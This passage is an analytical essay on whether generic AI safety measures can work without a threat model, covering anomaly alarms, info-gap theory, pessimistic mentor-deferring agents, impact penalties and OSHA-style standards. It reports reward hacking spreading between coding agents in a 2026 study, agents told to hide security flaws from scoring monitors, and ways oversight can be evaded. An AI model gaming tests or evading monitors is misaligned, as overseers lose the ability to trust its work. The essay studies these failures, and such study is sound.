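Suppose a company records how much data an AI agent sends out each minute. The readings follow a bell curve, and an alarm sounds whenever one is more than three standard deviations above or below the average. This looks like a generic measure because any large change in traffic will set off the alarm, whether the cause is a thief, a software fault or a model copying itself to another machine.

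If nothing is wrong, the alarm sounds on about 0.27% of readings, or roughly four times a day. Now suppose the agent begins to give customers subtly harmful advice while sending the same amount of data as before. The alarm still sounds on 0.27% of readings. If the bad advice goes on for an hour, the alarm has about a 15% chance of sounding during that hour, the same as in any hour when the agent behaves well. For this danger, the detector does no better than flagging minutes at random, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

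The alarm is also poor at detecting small changes in the quantity it does measure. A danger that shifts the traffic by three standard deviations sets it off on half of all readings, but a shift of one standard deviation sets it off on only about 2%.

The company could measure more things, but if it watches ten independent quantities with the same threshold, false alarms rise to about 2.7% of readings. To bring them back to 0.27%, it has to raise each threshold to about 3.6 standard deviations. A danger that shifts the quantity it was already measuring by three standard deviations is then caught on only 26% of readings instead of 50%. The wider coverage may still be worthwhile, but the company can't tell without some idea of which quantities a danger is likely to affect.

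### Info-gap theory and the best estimate

A planner who cannot detect unknown dangers might instead choose whichever option tolerates the most error, whatever its cause. Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, formalizes this idea without assigning probabilities. *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, a page from Technion, the Israeli university where Ben-Haim works, gives the central question as how wrong data and models can be while the result is still adequate.

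*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, sets out the theory's measure of robustness, which in one common notation is

α̂(q, r_c) = max { α ≥ 0 : R(q, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α, ũ) }

Here q is the option being considered, u is the unknown true state of the world, and ũ is the planner's best estimate of it. R(q, u) is how well the option turns out, and r_c is the worst result the planner will accept. U(α, ũ) is the set of states within a distance α of the estimate. An option's robustness is how far off the estimate can be, in any direction, before the result might become unacceptable. The planner picks the option with the highest robustness.

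Suppose the estimate is 10 and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 100. One option works if the true value is between 7 and 13, so it has a robustness of 3. Another works from 9 to 100 but has a robustness of only 1, because it fails below 9. Info-gap theory ranks the narrow option higher, although it works across 6% of the range and the wide option works across 91%.

Sniedovich, the most persistent critic of info-gap theory, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that the theory's robustness model is an instance of maximin, the older rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. He also argues that the model is inherently local, since it works outwards from the estimate. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), from his website, adds a theorem that vast regions of possibility may have no effect on the result. In the example, the wide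 option would still score 1 if it failed everywhere above 11. The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be very poor, but it gives the estimate a decisive role.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, begins his defence by arguing that people have to act on models they know to be imperfect. He cites John Locke's picture of a man who sits still and perishes because he has no wings to fly. He also argues that under severe uncertainty, aiming for an adequate result is usually more reliable than aiming for the best one, and that robust choices are often good bets even when nobody can calculate the odds. His evidence includes how animals feed and how financial markets behave, where competition would eliminate bad bettors.

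The example shows where each side is right. Suppose errors in the estimate follow a bell curve centred on 10 and cut off at 0. If their standard deviation is 2, the narrow option, which ranks higher under info-gap theory, works about 87% of the time and the wide one about 69%. If it is 5, the narrow option works about 46% of the time and the wide one about 59%. The two are equally likely to work when the standard deviation is about 3.5. Which option is better therefore depends on how wrong the estimate tends to be, and info-gap theory was designed to work without that information.

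Ben-Haim's defence works well for an engineer who has a reasonable estimate of the load on a beam. It is less helpful for a danger that nobody has identified, because there may be no estimate to start from. The dispute has lasted well over a decade, and Sniedovich was still publishing criticism in 2022 (*Review 2-2022*).

### What AI safety tests take for granted

A typical safety test gives one model a task and examines its output. This assumes that the fault will be in one place, be visible in the output, and come from a single agent. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that it also assumes a model behaves the same way under test as it will in use.

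In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many serious failures do not fit this picture. A user can spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages, so a check on each message finds nothing wrong. An agent with a permanent memory can store a false statement in one session and treat it as established fact long after that session has ended. A system that looks up documents can cite a real source for a conclusion the source does not support. In each case, the individual outputs may look plausible, and the fault lies in how they fit together.

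Kasneci and Kasneci's most troubling claim is that some failures weaken the means of correcting failures. If a tool is right for months, its users may stop checking it and so miss a rare serious error. A safeguard that relies on human review would then be weakest when it was needed. Their paper is a perspective with a proposed framework. They show that the usual assumptions can be wrong, but do not estimate how common such failures are. However, there is now experimental evidence on the assumption about single agents.

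### Cheating that spreads between agents

In November 2026, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The experiments, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), included 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model that submitted work. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

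Some agents worked alone, and others could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. In most versions of the record, a label showed whether each program had been accepted. A program that passed the visible tests counted as accepted, even if it had passed by cheating. The results below are all for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but come from several experiments with somewhat different sets of problems.

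| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

A safety team that tested this model on its own would have measured a 7% cheating rate. In live teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. That comparison is not fully controlled, since what an agent saw depended on what its teammates had done. But Vaid also set the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

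Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent could see six neighbours' programs, without any labels. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and 64 were set up to be honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the others that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

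These results are strong evidence against testing agents only in isolation, but they don't show that teamwork by itself makes agents cheat. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated, and Vaid traced the difference between this rate and the 7% to the sentence about acceptance. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Vaid also planted a cheat at the start of most of the experiments, and all the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work.

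The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.

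Some safeguards could still work despite the assumption about single agents. Vaid's AI reviewer judged each program separately, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats were easy to see in individual agents' output, but their cause was what those agents had read. A rejected cheat could still spread because it stayed in the record, where other agents could find it. Of the 172 agents that read a cheat, 59 went on to cheat.

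Warnings from honest agents are a more general safeguard, since an agent can warn its teammates about any problem it notices. But they worked well only if they reached the team before the system approved the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. This dependence on timing is the kind of unstated condition that the hidden-assumption objection is about. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

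### How much a general measure has to assume

The counting argument depends on treating every set of dangers as equally likely, and nobody who works on AI safety believes that. If it were true, finding a thousand ways to trick a chatbot would not help anyone predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this way of counting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption misguided and say it seems absurd in any real situation.

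Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, does not recommend it as a belief, and accepts that some problems may be likelier than others. But he adds that showing this does not by itself favour any particular method. A given detector might do badly on the likelier problems, so its users still need a reason to think it suits the dangers they will meet.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on weighting all situations equally. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method is therefore biased towards some situations. This refutes a company's claim that its monitor assumes nothing, but it doesn't show that the monitor needs a full threat model, because the bias could be much less specific than that.

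Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that a very broad bias can be useful. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost all possible data are complex in this sense. For example, at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data, however, compress well. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. They could prove that the networks would do better than chance on new cases, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. A preference for simple patterns was enough for networks designed for one kind of data to work on another.

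Dangers may not be simple in the same way. Goldblum and colleagues studied ordinary prediction problems, which they distinguish from cases where a trained model receives inputs unlike its training data or chosen to fool it. Engineers also tend to fix the failures with obvious patterns first, so the remaining ones may be harder to predict than a random sample of failures.

A small extension of the counting argument shows how much difference a modest assumption can make. Suppose a detector flags a fraction f of behaviours, and that a flagged behaviour is r times as likely to be dangerous as one it leaves alone. The share of dangers it catches is then

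fr / (fr + 1 − f)

When r is 1, the share of dangers caught is f, which is the no-free-lunch result. If the detector flags 10% of behaviours and r is 3, it catches 25% of the dangers. If r is 20, it catches 69%. The company needs some reason to believe that r is well above 1, but it does not have to know what the dangers are or how they cause harm. It also has to know roughly how large r is, because catching 90% of the dangers while flagging only 10% of behaviours would require an r of 81.

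The formula also shows that the theorem limits only selective measures. If f is 1, the share is 1 for any r. A company that halts every run halts the dangerous ones without having to recognise them, but it also loses all the useful work, and it is still not protected against a stolen copy of the model. Limits on the computing power used for training, which a later section examines, similarly avoid some of the need to recognise dangerous runs.

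Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a way to treat the assumptions that remain. Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit model of the problem, and researchers can show theoretically that these methods do well relative to that model. A method can then be general even though each use involves a particular assumption, because the user states the assumption openly and can change it. The fault hypotheses that Kopetz describes also state assumptions openly, for computers in aircraft and cars. A company could likewise publish its alarm with a list of the quantities it measures and the kinds of harm that would leave all of them unchanged. The objection's third premise, which treats any set of necessary features as a threat model, is therefore the easiest to reject. "Harm will disturb at least one of these ten quantities" is an assumption that may be false, but it is true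 of many dangers that nobody has listed.

The objection is strongest when somebody chooses the danger after studying the safeguard. Unlike a software fault, an attacker will look for a method that doesn't affect the quantities an alarm measures, as Microsoft's testers did with their chains of small steps. Flagged behaviours can then be less likely to be dangerous than unflagged ones. If they are only a tenth as likely, a detector that flags 10% of behaviours catches about 1% of the dangers, compared with about 10% if it flagged at random.

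## The reply that caution and oversight can be defined exactly

Several researchers have written exact definitions of caution that mention no danger, and so have tried to assume even less about danger than an alarm on ten quantities requires. The vagueness objection doesn't apply to such a definition, because an observer with the agent's records could in principle work out whether the agent had followed it. The hidden-assumption objection may still apply, depending on what the definition's proofs and tests take for granted.

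### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that learns from rewards but is pessimistic about whatever it doesn't know. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as observations come in. At each step it does the following:

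1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold, β.
2. It judges each plan by the lowest value that any of the kept models predicts for it.
3. It picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.
4. If that value is too low, it lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a human or a program already known to be safe.

Suppose an agent that manages a company's computers is deciding whether to delete some old backups. In its most likely model, with probability 0.6, the backups are useless and deleting them is worth 10. In another, with probability 0.3, they are occasionally useful and deleting them is worth 8. In the last, with probability 0.1, they hold the only copy of the customer records and deleting them is worth −100. For simplicity, assume the agent defers to the mentor whenever a plan's worst value is below zero.

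With a threshold of 0.85, the agent keeps only the two most likely models, because their combined probability is 0.9. The worst value among them is 8, so the agent deletes the backups. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent must also keep the last model. The worst value is then −100, so the agent defers.

A low threshold can make this agent more reckless than an ordinary agent that goes by average value. The plan's average value over all three models is 6 + 2.4 − 10 = −1.6, so the ordinary agent would reject the plan that the 0.85 agent accepts. The high threshold makes the agent more cautious than the ordinary one. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 100, the average would be +3.4 and the ordinary agent would go ahead, but the 0.95 agent would still defer.

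In the full version, rewards run from 0 to 1 and the rule for deferring is more elaborate. The agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the mentor's value beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever even its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

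Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about unprecedented events. Let E be any event that has not yet happened and that a program could recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the record of what the agent has done and observed. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability that the agent initially assigned to one particular world, which is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward after that.

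The proof relies on the real world and this doomed copy producing the same observations until E happens. No evidence before then can separate them, so the copy stays as probable, relative to the real world, as it was at the start. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models that the agent keeps. Any plan that leads to E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either prefers another plan or defers. The argument works for every event that meets the conditions, including events that nobody has imagined, so the designers don't have to specify which events are bad.

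An agent that always deferred would also be safe, but it would be useless. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run their agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

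### What the pessimistic agent assumes

In the backup example, somebody had to think of the world in which the backups mattered. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by giving the agent every world-model that a program can compute within the limits on time and memory. Their proof requires one of these models to match the real world, which is a mild assumption if the limits are generous.

Generous limits, however, admit so many models that nobody can carry out the calculations, and Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is practical only with a very simple set. The doomed copy may also start with a tiny probability. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the real world and the doomed copy would both gain probability as other models made wrong predictions. But they would gain in proportion, so an event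 that started out far less plausible than the real world would remain so.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor. If the mentor causes a disaster once, the event is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem does not rule out the agent repeating it. The measure therefore leaves out familiar dangers, such as a type of fraud that the mentor has already let through, even though it covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

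Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar guarantee from a simpler agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent sees a chance p that a reward of −L is about to begin and last forever, its predicted value is at most

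1 − (L + 1)p

With L set at 999, a chance of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor. The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it, but the chance of this falls to 1% by the millionth step.

This agent never causes an event before a mentor does, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the minimum L, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative. The proof doesn't depend on how the event does harm, but the guarantee requires a much smaller L for events that are simple to describe, and nobody knows how long the shortest program that recognises a real disaster would be.

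Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent avoids achievements beyond its mentors because it cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. They add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop. But they point out that the mentor has to know only one safe action and need not recognise every catastrophic one. That is a much easier job than that of the human reviewers whom Microsoft's testers wore down with requests.

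Other methods for avoiding irreparable mistakes rely on stronger assumptions than access to a trustworthy mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes some in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic, and others in which the agent starts with a completely safe policy and somebody resets it periodically.

Even a good mentor is not enough if the agent cannot learn how the mentor chooses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of situations, each with some chance of catastrophe. The chances of survival multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that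 in the worst case an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided.

The result is far better if we also assume that the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for standard methods to learn. For such cases, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that makes both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of questions shrink towards zero. Neither assumption refers to a specific danger, but the agent inherits the mentor's blind spots. If the mentor cannot tell a hard-working employee's midnight download from a thief's, the agent won't learn to either.

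These proofs assume much less than a threat model would. The hidden-assumption objection still holds in a weaker form, because the guarantee fails if the mentor is careless or the event is too complex. But the designers have at least stated those conditions, and someone can examine the mentor without knowing which danger to expect.

### Penalising changes to what an agent could do

An agent without a mentor could do nothing when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) takes this approach with an agent that may abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead compares each action with doing nothing, and penalises the action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no reason to care about a vase, but AUP penalises it for breaking one because it could then no longer do anything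 that requires the vase intact.

The reward that the agent tries to maximise is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking that action, where i is one of n other goals, called auxiliary goals. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for making itself much more capable.

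Suppose the robot earns 5 by taking a short route that breaks the vase, or 4 by going round it. Breaking the vase changes its prospects on the auxiliary goals by 4 on average, and going round changes them by 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the short route scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the long one 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so the robot goes round the vase. If λ is 0.1, the short route scores 4.6 and the long one 3.95, so the robot breaks the vase. If λ is 10, both routes have negative scores and the robot stays where it is. Although the formula is exact, the robot's behaviour depends on the value of λ, which somebody has to choose.

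The first tests of AUP used tiny grid worlds with a few dozen possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of test environments, said the method needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested it in SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that moves through the grid and earns rewards for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each run with what they would have been if the agent had not interfered.

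Turner and colleagues gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, which they did not design by hand. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They compared this agent with one they trained with a standard method, PPO, without any penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
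|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The agent could see the green cells, but neither its reward nor its penalty singled them out for protection, so this is good evidence that a penalty can reduce harms its designers have not named. A simpler penalty, on any change from the starting position, protected green cells better than AUP did in two of the still worlds, though the agent earned less reward. The simpler penalty failed when new cells kept appearing, and the agent using it usually earned no reward.

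The results also depended on choices that nobody knew how to make in advance. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed number with a random combination of what was on the screen, side effects fell substantially in the task with new cells but only slightly in the others. Using more than two auxiliary goals worked poorly, and they could not explain why, since extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. The penalty shapes only the behaviour that the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

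The hidden-assumption objection has more force here than against the pessimistic agent. An action isn't penalized if it leaves the auxiliary goals as easy to pursue as before. An agent that reads a patient's private records aloud in a waiting room might not damage anything its auxiliary goals depend on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also question the assumption that doing nothing is safe. An agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

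Lindner and colleagues discuss a subtler problem with AUP's baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the agent foresees this, it incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. Comparing each action with what would have happened if the agent had never acted would solve this problem but create another. An agent that had rescued a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because without the agent the vase would have fallen. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory. They also note that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes a great deal, so a strong penalty can stop the agent from acting at all.

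Later work made AUP's main assumption more explicit. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the agent as one that will learn its true objective only after a delay, and shows that it should meanwhile preserve its ability to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. The designer must specify which objectives are plausible and how long the delay might be. This is less demanding than listing dangers, because many different dangers, such as a fire, a flood or a broken conveyor belt, would interfere with a single objective like running a factory. But the method offers little protection for anything that none of the listed objectives depends on.

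### Safety reserves and other engineering principles

Engineers used general precautions long before AI researchers did. Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) looked for a machine learning counterpart to each category.

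| Category | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fireproof materials instead of flammable ones | Models that people can interpret and that rely on causes |
| Safety reserves | A bridge stronger than its expected load requires | Training for more than average accuracy |
| Safe failure | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | A person who labels difficult or rare cases |
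| Procedural safeguards | Training for operators | Careful design of what users see and do |

These principles differ in how much a designer needs to know. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) gives an airship without hydrogen as an example of inherently safe design. The designer had to know that hydrogen burns, but did not have to predict what would ignite it. Safe failure doesn't require diagnosing the fault, but like AUP it needs a safe state to fall back on. A train can usually stop safely, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

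A safety reserve is the easiest of these principles to put into numbers. Suppose engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 40 tonnes. With a safety factor of 2, they design it to carry 80. The heaviest load turns out to be 50 tonnes, 25% more than they expected. The steel is 20% weaker than specified, which lowers the bridge's strength to 64 tonnes, and a mistake in the theory of how the joints behave lowers it by another 15%, to 54.4 tonnes. The bridge can still carry the load, but with a safety factor of 1.5 its strength would have been only 40.8 tonnes and it would have collapsed.

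The engineers did not have to predict any of these errors. Together the errors use up a factor of 1.25 / (0.80 × 0.85) = 1.84, and any other combination with a factor below 2 would have been equally harmless. The engineers only needed to know to worry about the load, though a flood could still wash away the riverbed under a pier.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) shows what a comparable reserve might look like for AI. It proposes safety buffers for the most advanced models, based partly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

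risk measure = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how widely it reaches into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, the measure is a tenth of its effective training compute. If its developer doubles its reach by connecting it to more systems, the measure doubles too, regardless of what the model might do in those systems.

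The choice of quantities still excludes some dangers. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a powerful model in a sealed test environment would score zero, so the proposal sets a minimum reach for models above a certain capability. A chatbot that only talks would also score low because it has very little autonomy, even if long conversations with it were harming many of its users. Choosing these quantities therefore builds in part of a threat model, in which the danger comes from capable, widely connected systems that act on their own. The quantities don't specify who would misuse such a system or how it would go wrong, so the buffer is still more general than a filter for weapons questions.

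### Use on current language models

So far, the constructions that assume least have also been the hardest to use. Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments with their agent to future work. The theory might be applied to language models, which developers often train with a penalty for straying from a trusted earlier version. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic form of this penalty, based on the principle "Don't do anything I might never do". The model would have to be allowed to do nothing when no action satisfied the principle.

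Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, brought AUP closer to current systems by adapting its penalty and testing it on programming agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and models from the GPT-5.4 family. Each agent proposed several fixes for a real software bug, and the researchers had secretly told it to hide a security flaw in some of them. Smaller models scored each fix, with instructions to flag anything suspicious but no information about which flaws to expect. The adapted penalty measured how far these scores differed from the scores of a minimal fix, which took the place of doing nothing, rather than how an action changed the agent's prospects of achieving other goals.

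They also found a way to avoid choosing λ by hand. After each decision the system adjusts λ according to

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the chosen fix contained a hidden flaw and 0 otherwise. The target α is the share of flawed fixes the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.3, as in the experiment, and a target of 5%, each flawed fix raises λ by 0.285 and each clean one lowers it by 0.015. After one flawed fix, the system therefore needs 19 clean ones to return to its earlier level of caution.

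The share of flawed fixes stayed close to the target over a wide range of settings. With strict targets, however, the system solved only about half as many problems as the agent did without oversight. The experiment was still a successful test of an exact and fairly general form of caution on capable models, although on a benchmark and not in ordinary use.

Overman and Bayati state that their method needs a harmless baseline and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. For unlisted dangers, its most serious assumption is that somebody finds out afterwards whether a decision did harm. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. If an agent caused a kind of harm that nobody recognised, the system would record a loss of 0 each time and λ would go down, making the system less cautious while the harm continued.

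## The reply that open wording is deliberate and gains content in use

Lawmakers often leave wording open on purpose. A speed limit is a rule, because it fixes in advance what drivers must do. "Drive with care for the conditions" is a standard, which states an aim and leaves a police officer or a court to judge later whether a driver met it. The standard has many borderline cases, but it also covers ice, fog and animals on the road without listing them. Defenders of generic AI safety measures can argue that phrases like "effective oversight" work the same way, meaning little when first written and gaining content with each decision about what they require.

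### When a rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what they require. They decide this before people act for a rule, and only afterwards for a standard. He treats a law's level of detail as a separate question. A speed limit is simple but settled in advance, while a court applying a standard may weigh many factors. A critic of open wording may therefore want more detail or an earlier decision, which are different demands.

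Some invented figures show when each is cheaper. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write, because officials must study the problem first, and 1 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use, because companies and judges have to work out what it requires in each new case. After n uses the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 5n, so the rule is cheaper only from the 23rd use onwards. The rule costs 102 and the standard 20 for a danger that comes up twice, compared with 1,100 and 5,010 for one that comes up a thousand times.

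The standard's advantage is greater when nobody knows which dangers will arise. Suppose a regulator can think of 50 ways for an AI agent to do damage, but only two will ever happen, ten times each. Writing 50 rules and applying two of them costs 5,020. A single standard that covers all 50 costs 110. The standard also applies to a 51st way that the regulator didn't think of and so wouldn't have written a rule for.

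The reply works much better for open wording in laws than in pledges, because it assumes that somebody has the authority to decide what the standard means. Courts have that authority, as do inspectors whose decisions a company can appeal. But nobody has the authority to decide what a company's own promise to "exercise caution" means, and no one has announced a way to enforce the "morally binding" Joint Commitment.

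### The duty to remove "recognized" hazards

American workplace safety law has relied on an open standard for more than fifty years. Its general duty clause, as quoted in the University of Utah's *General Duty Clause*, requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the law, also has detailed standards for particular hazards. It uses the clause only where none of those standards applies. Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, sets out what OSHA must prove:

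1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
2. The hazard was recognized.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

OSHA has used the clause against dangers that no federal standard covered at the time. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* gives three examples: combustible dust; diacetyl, a butter flavouring that can destroy workers' lungs; and gas blows, in which workers clean pipes by forcing gas through them.

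The duty becomes more definite as evidence builds up. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* explains that OSHA can prove an employer's knowledge from company memos, safety rules that name the hazard, near-miss reports, earlier inspections, or a repair the employer made but didn't maintain. Recognition by the employer's industry also counts, according to the National Law Review. OSHA cannot enforce an industry's voluntary standard, but it can use one to show that the industry knows about a hazard and has a workable remedy. For example, when a trade association publishes advice on dust explosions, it makes the clause more exact for every member.

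OSHA does not always succeed. In *Americold Logistics*, a judge at OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges, threw out a citation that followed an incident in March 2023. OSHA had not shown that the company knew of the hazardous conditions or could have discovered them with reasonable diligence, or that its existing safety programme was inadequate. Some of OSHA's proposed remedies only described a desired result, and others were too vague for the judge to assess whether they were feasible. The vagueness objection succeeded here against OSHA's case rather than against the law. An open duty still requires somebody to be specific, and in this system that is whoever alleges a breach.

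The clause covers hazards that the regulator has not listed, but they must be "recognized", which excludes hazards unknown to both the employer and its industry. If workers fall ill from a chemical that everyone believed harmless, the first factory where this happens has a good defence, but a second factory that has heard about the first may not. A similar duty on AI developers would apply to a company that ignored a memo warning that its agents could break out of their test environment, but not to one whose system failed in a way nobody had imagined. Lawmakers could drop the word "recognized", but companies would then be liable for dangers they had no way of knowing about, and the threat of a fine can't make anyone guard against those.

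Safety+Health adds that heavier use of the clause may lead OSHA to write specific standards. This may be because, as in the invented figures, a rule becomes worth writing once the same hazard has come up often enough.

### Making companies write their own rules

Other laws require each company to supply the missing detail itself. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this approach, called management-based regulation, in 2003, using food safety as one of their examples. A company must identify its own risks, write procedures to control them, monitor the results and keep records. Whether a factory makes ice cream or sausages, the regulator needs to know that it has worked out where contamination could get in and that the staff follow the plan.

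In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that this suits AI because its uses and failures are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. They cite an MIT repository that lists more than a thousand AI risks. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable, which is exact and easy to check but still lets a model discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race. A company with a duty to look for discrimination would at least have to examine the model's results.

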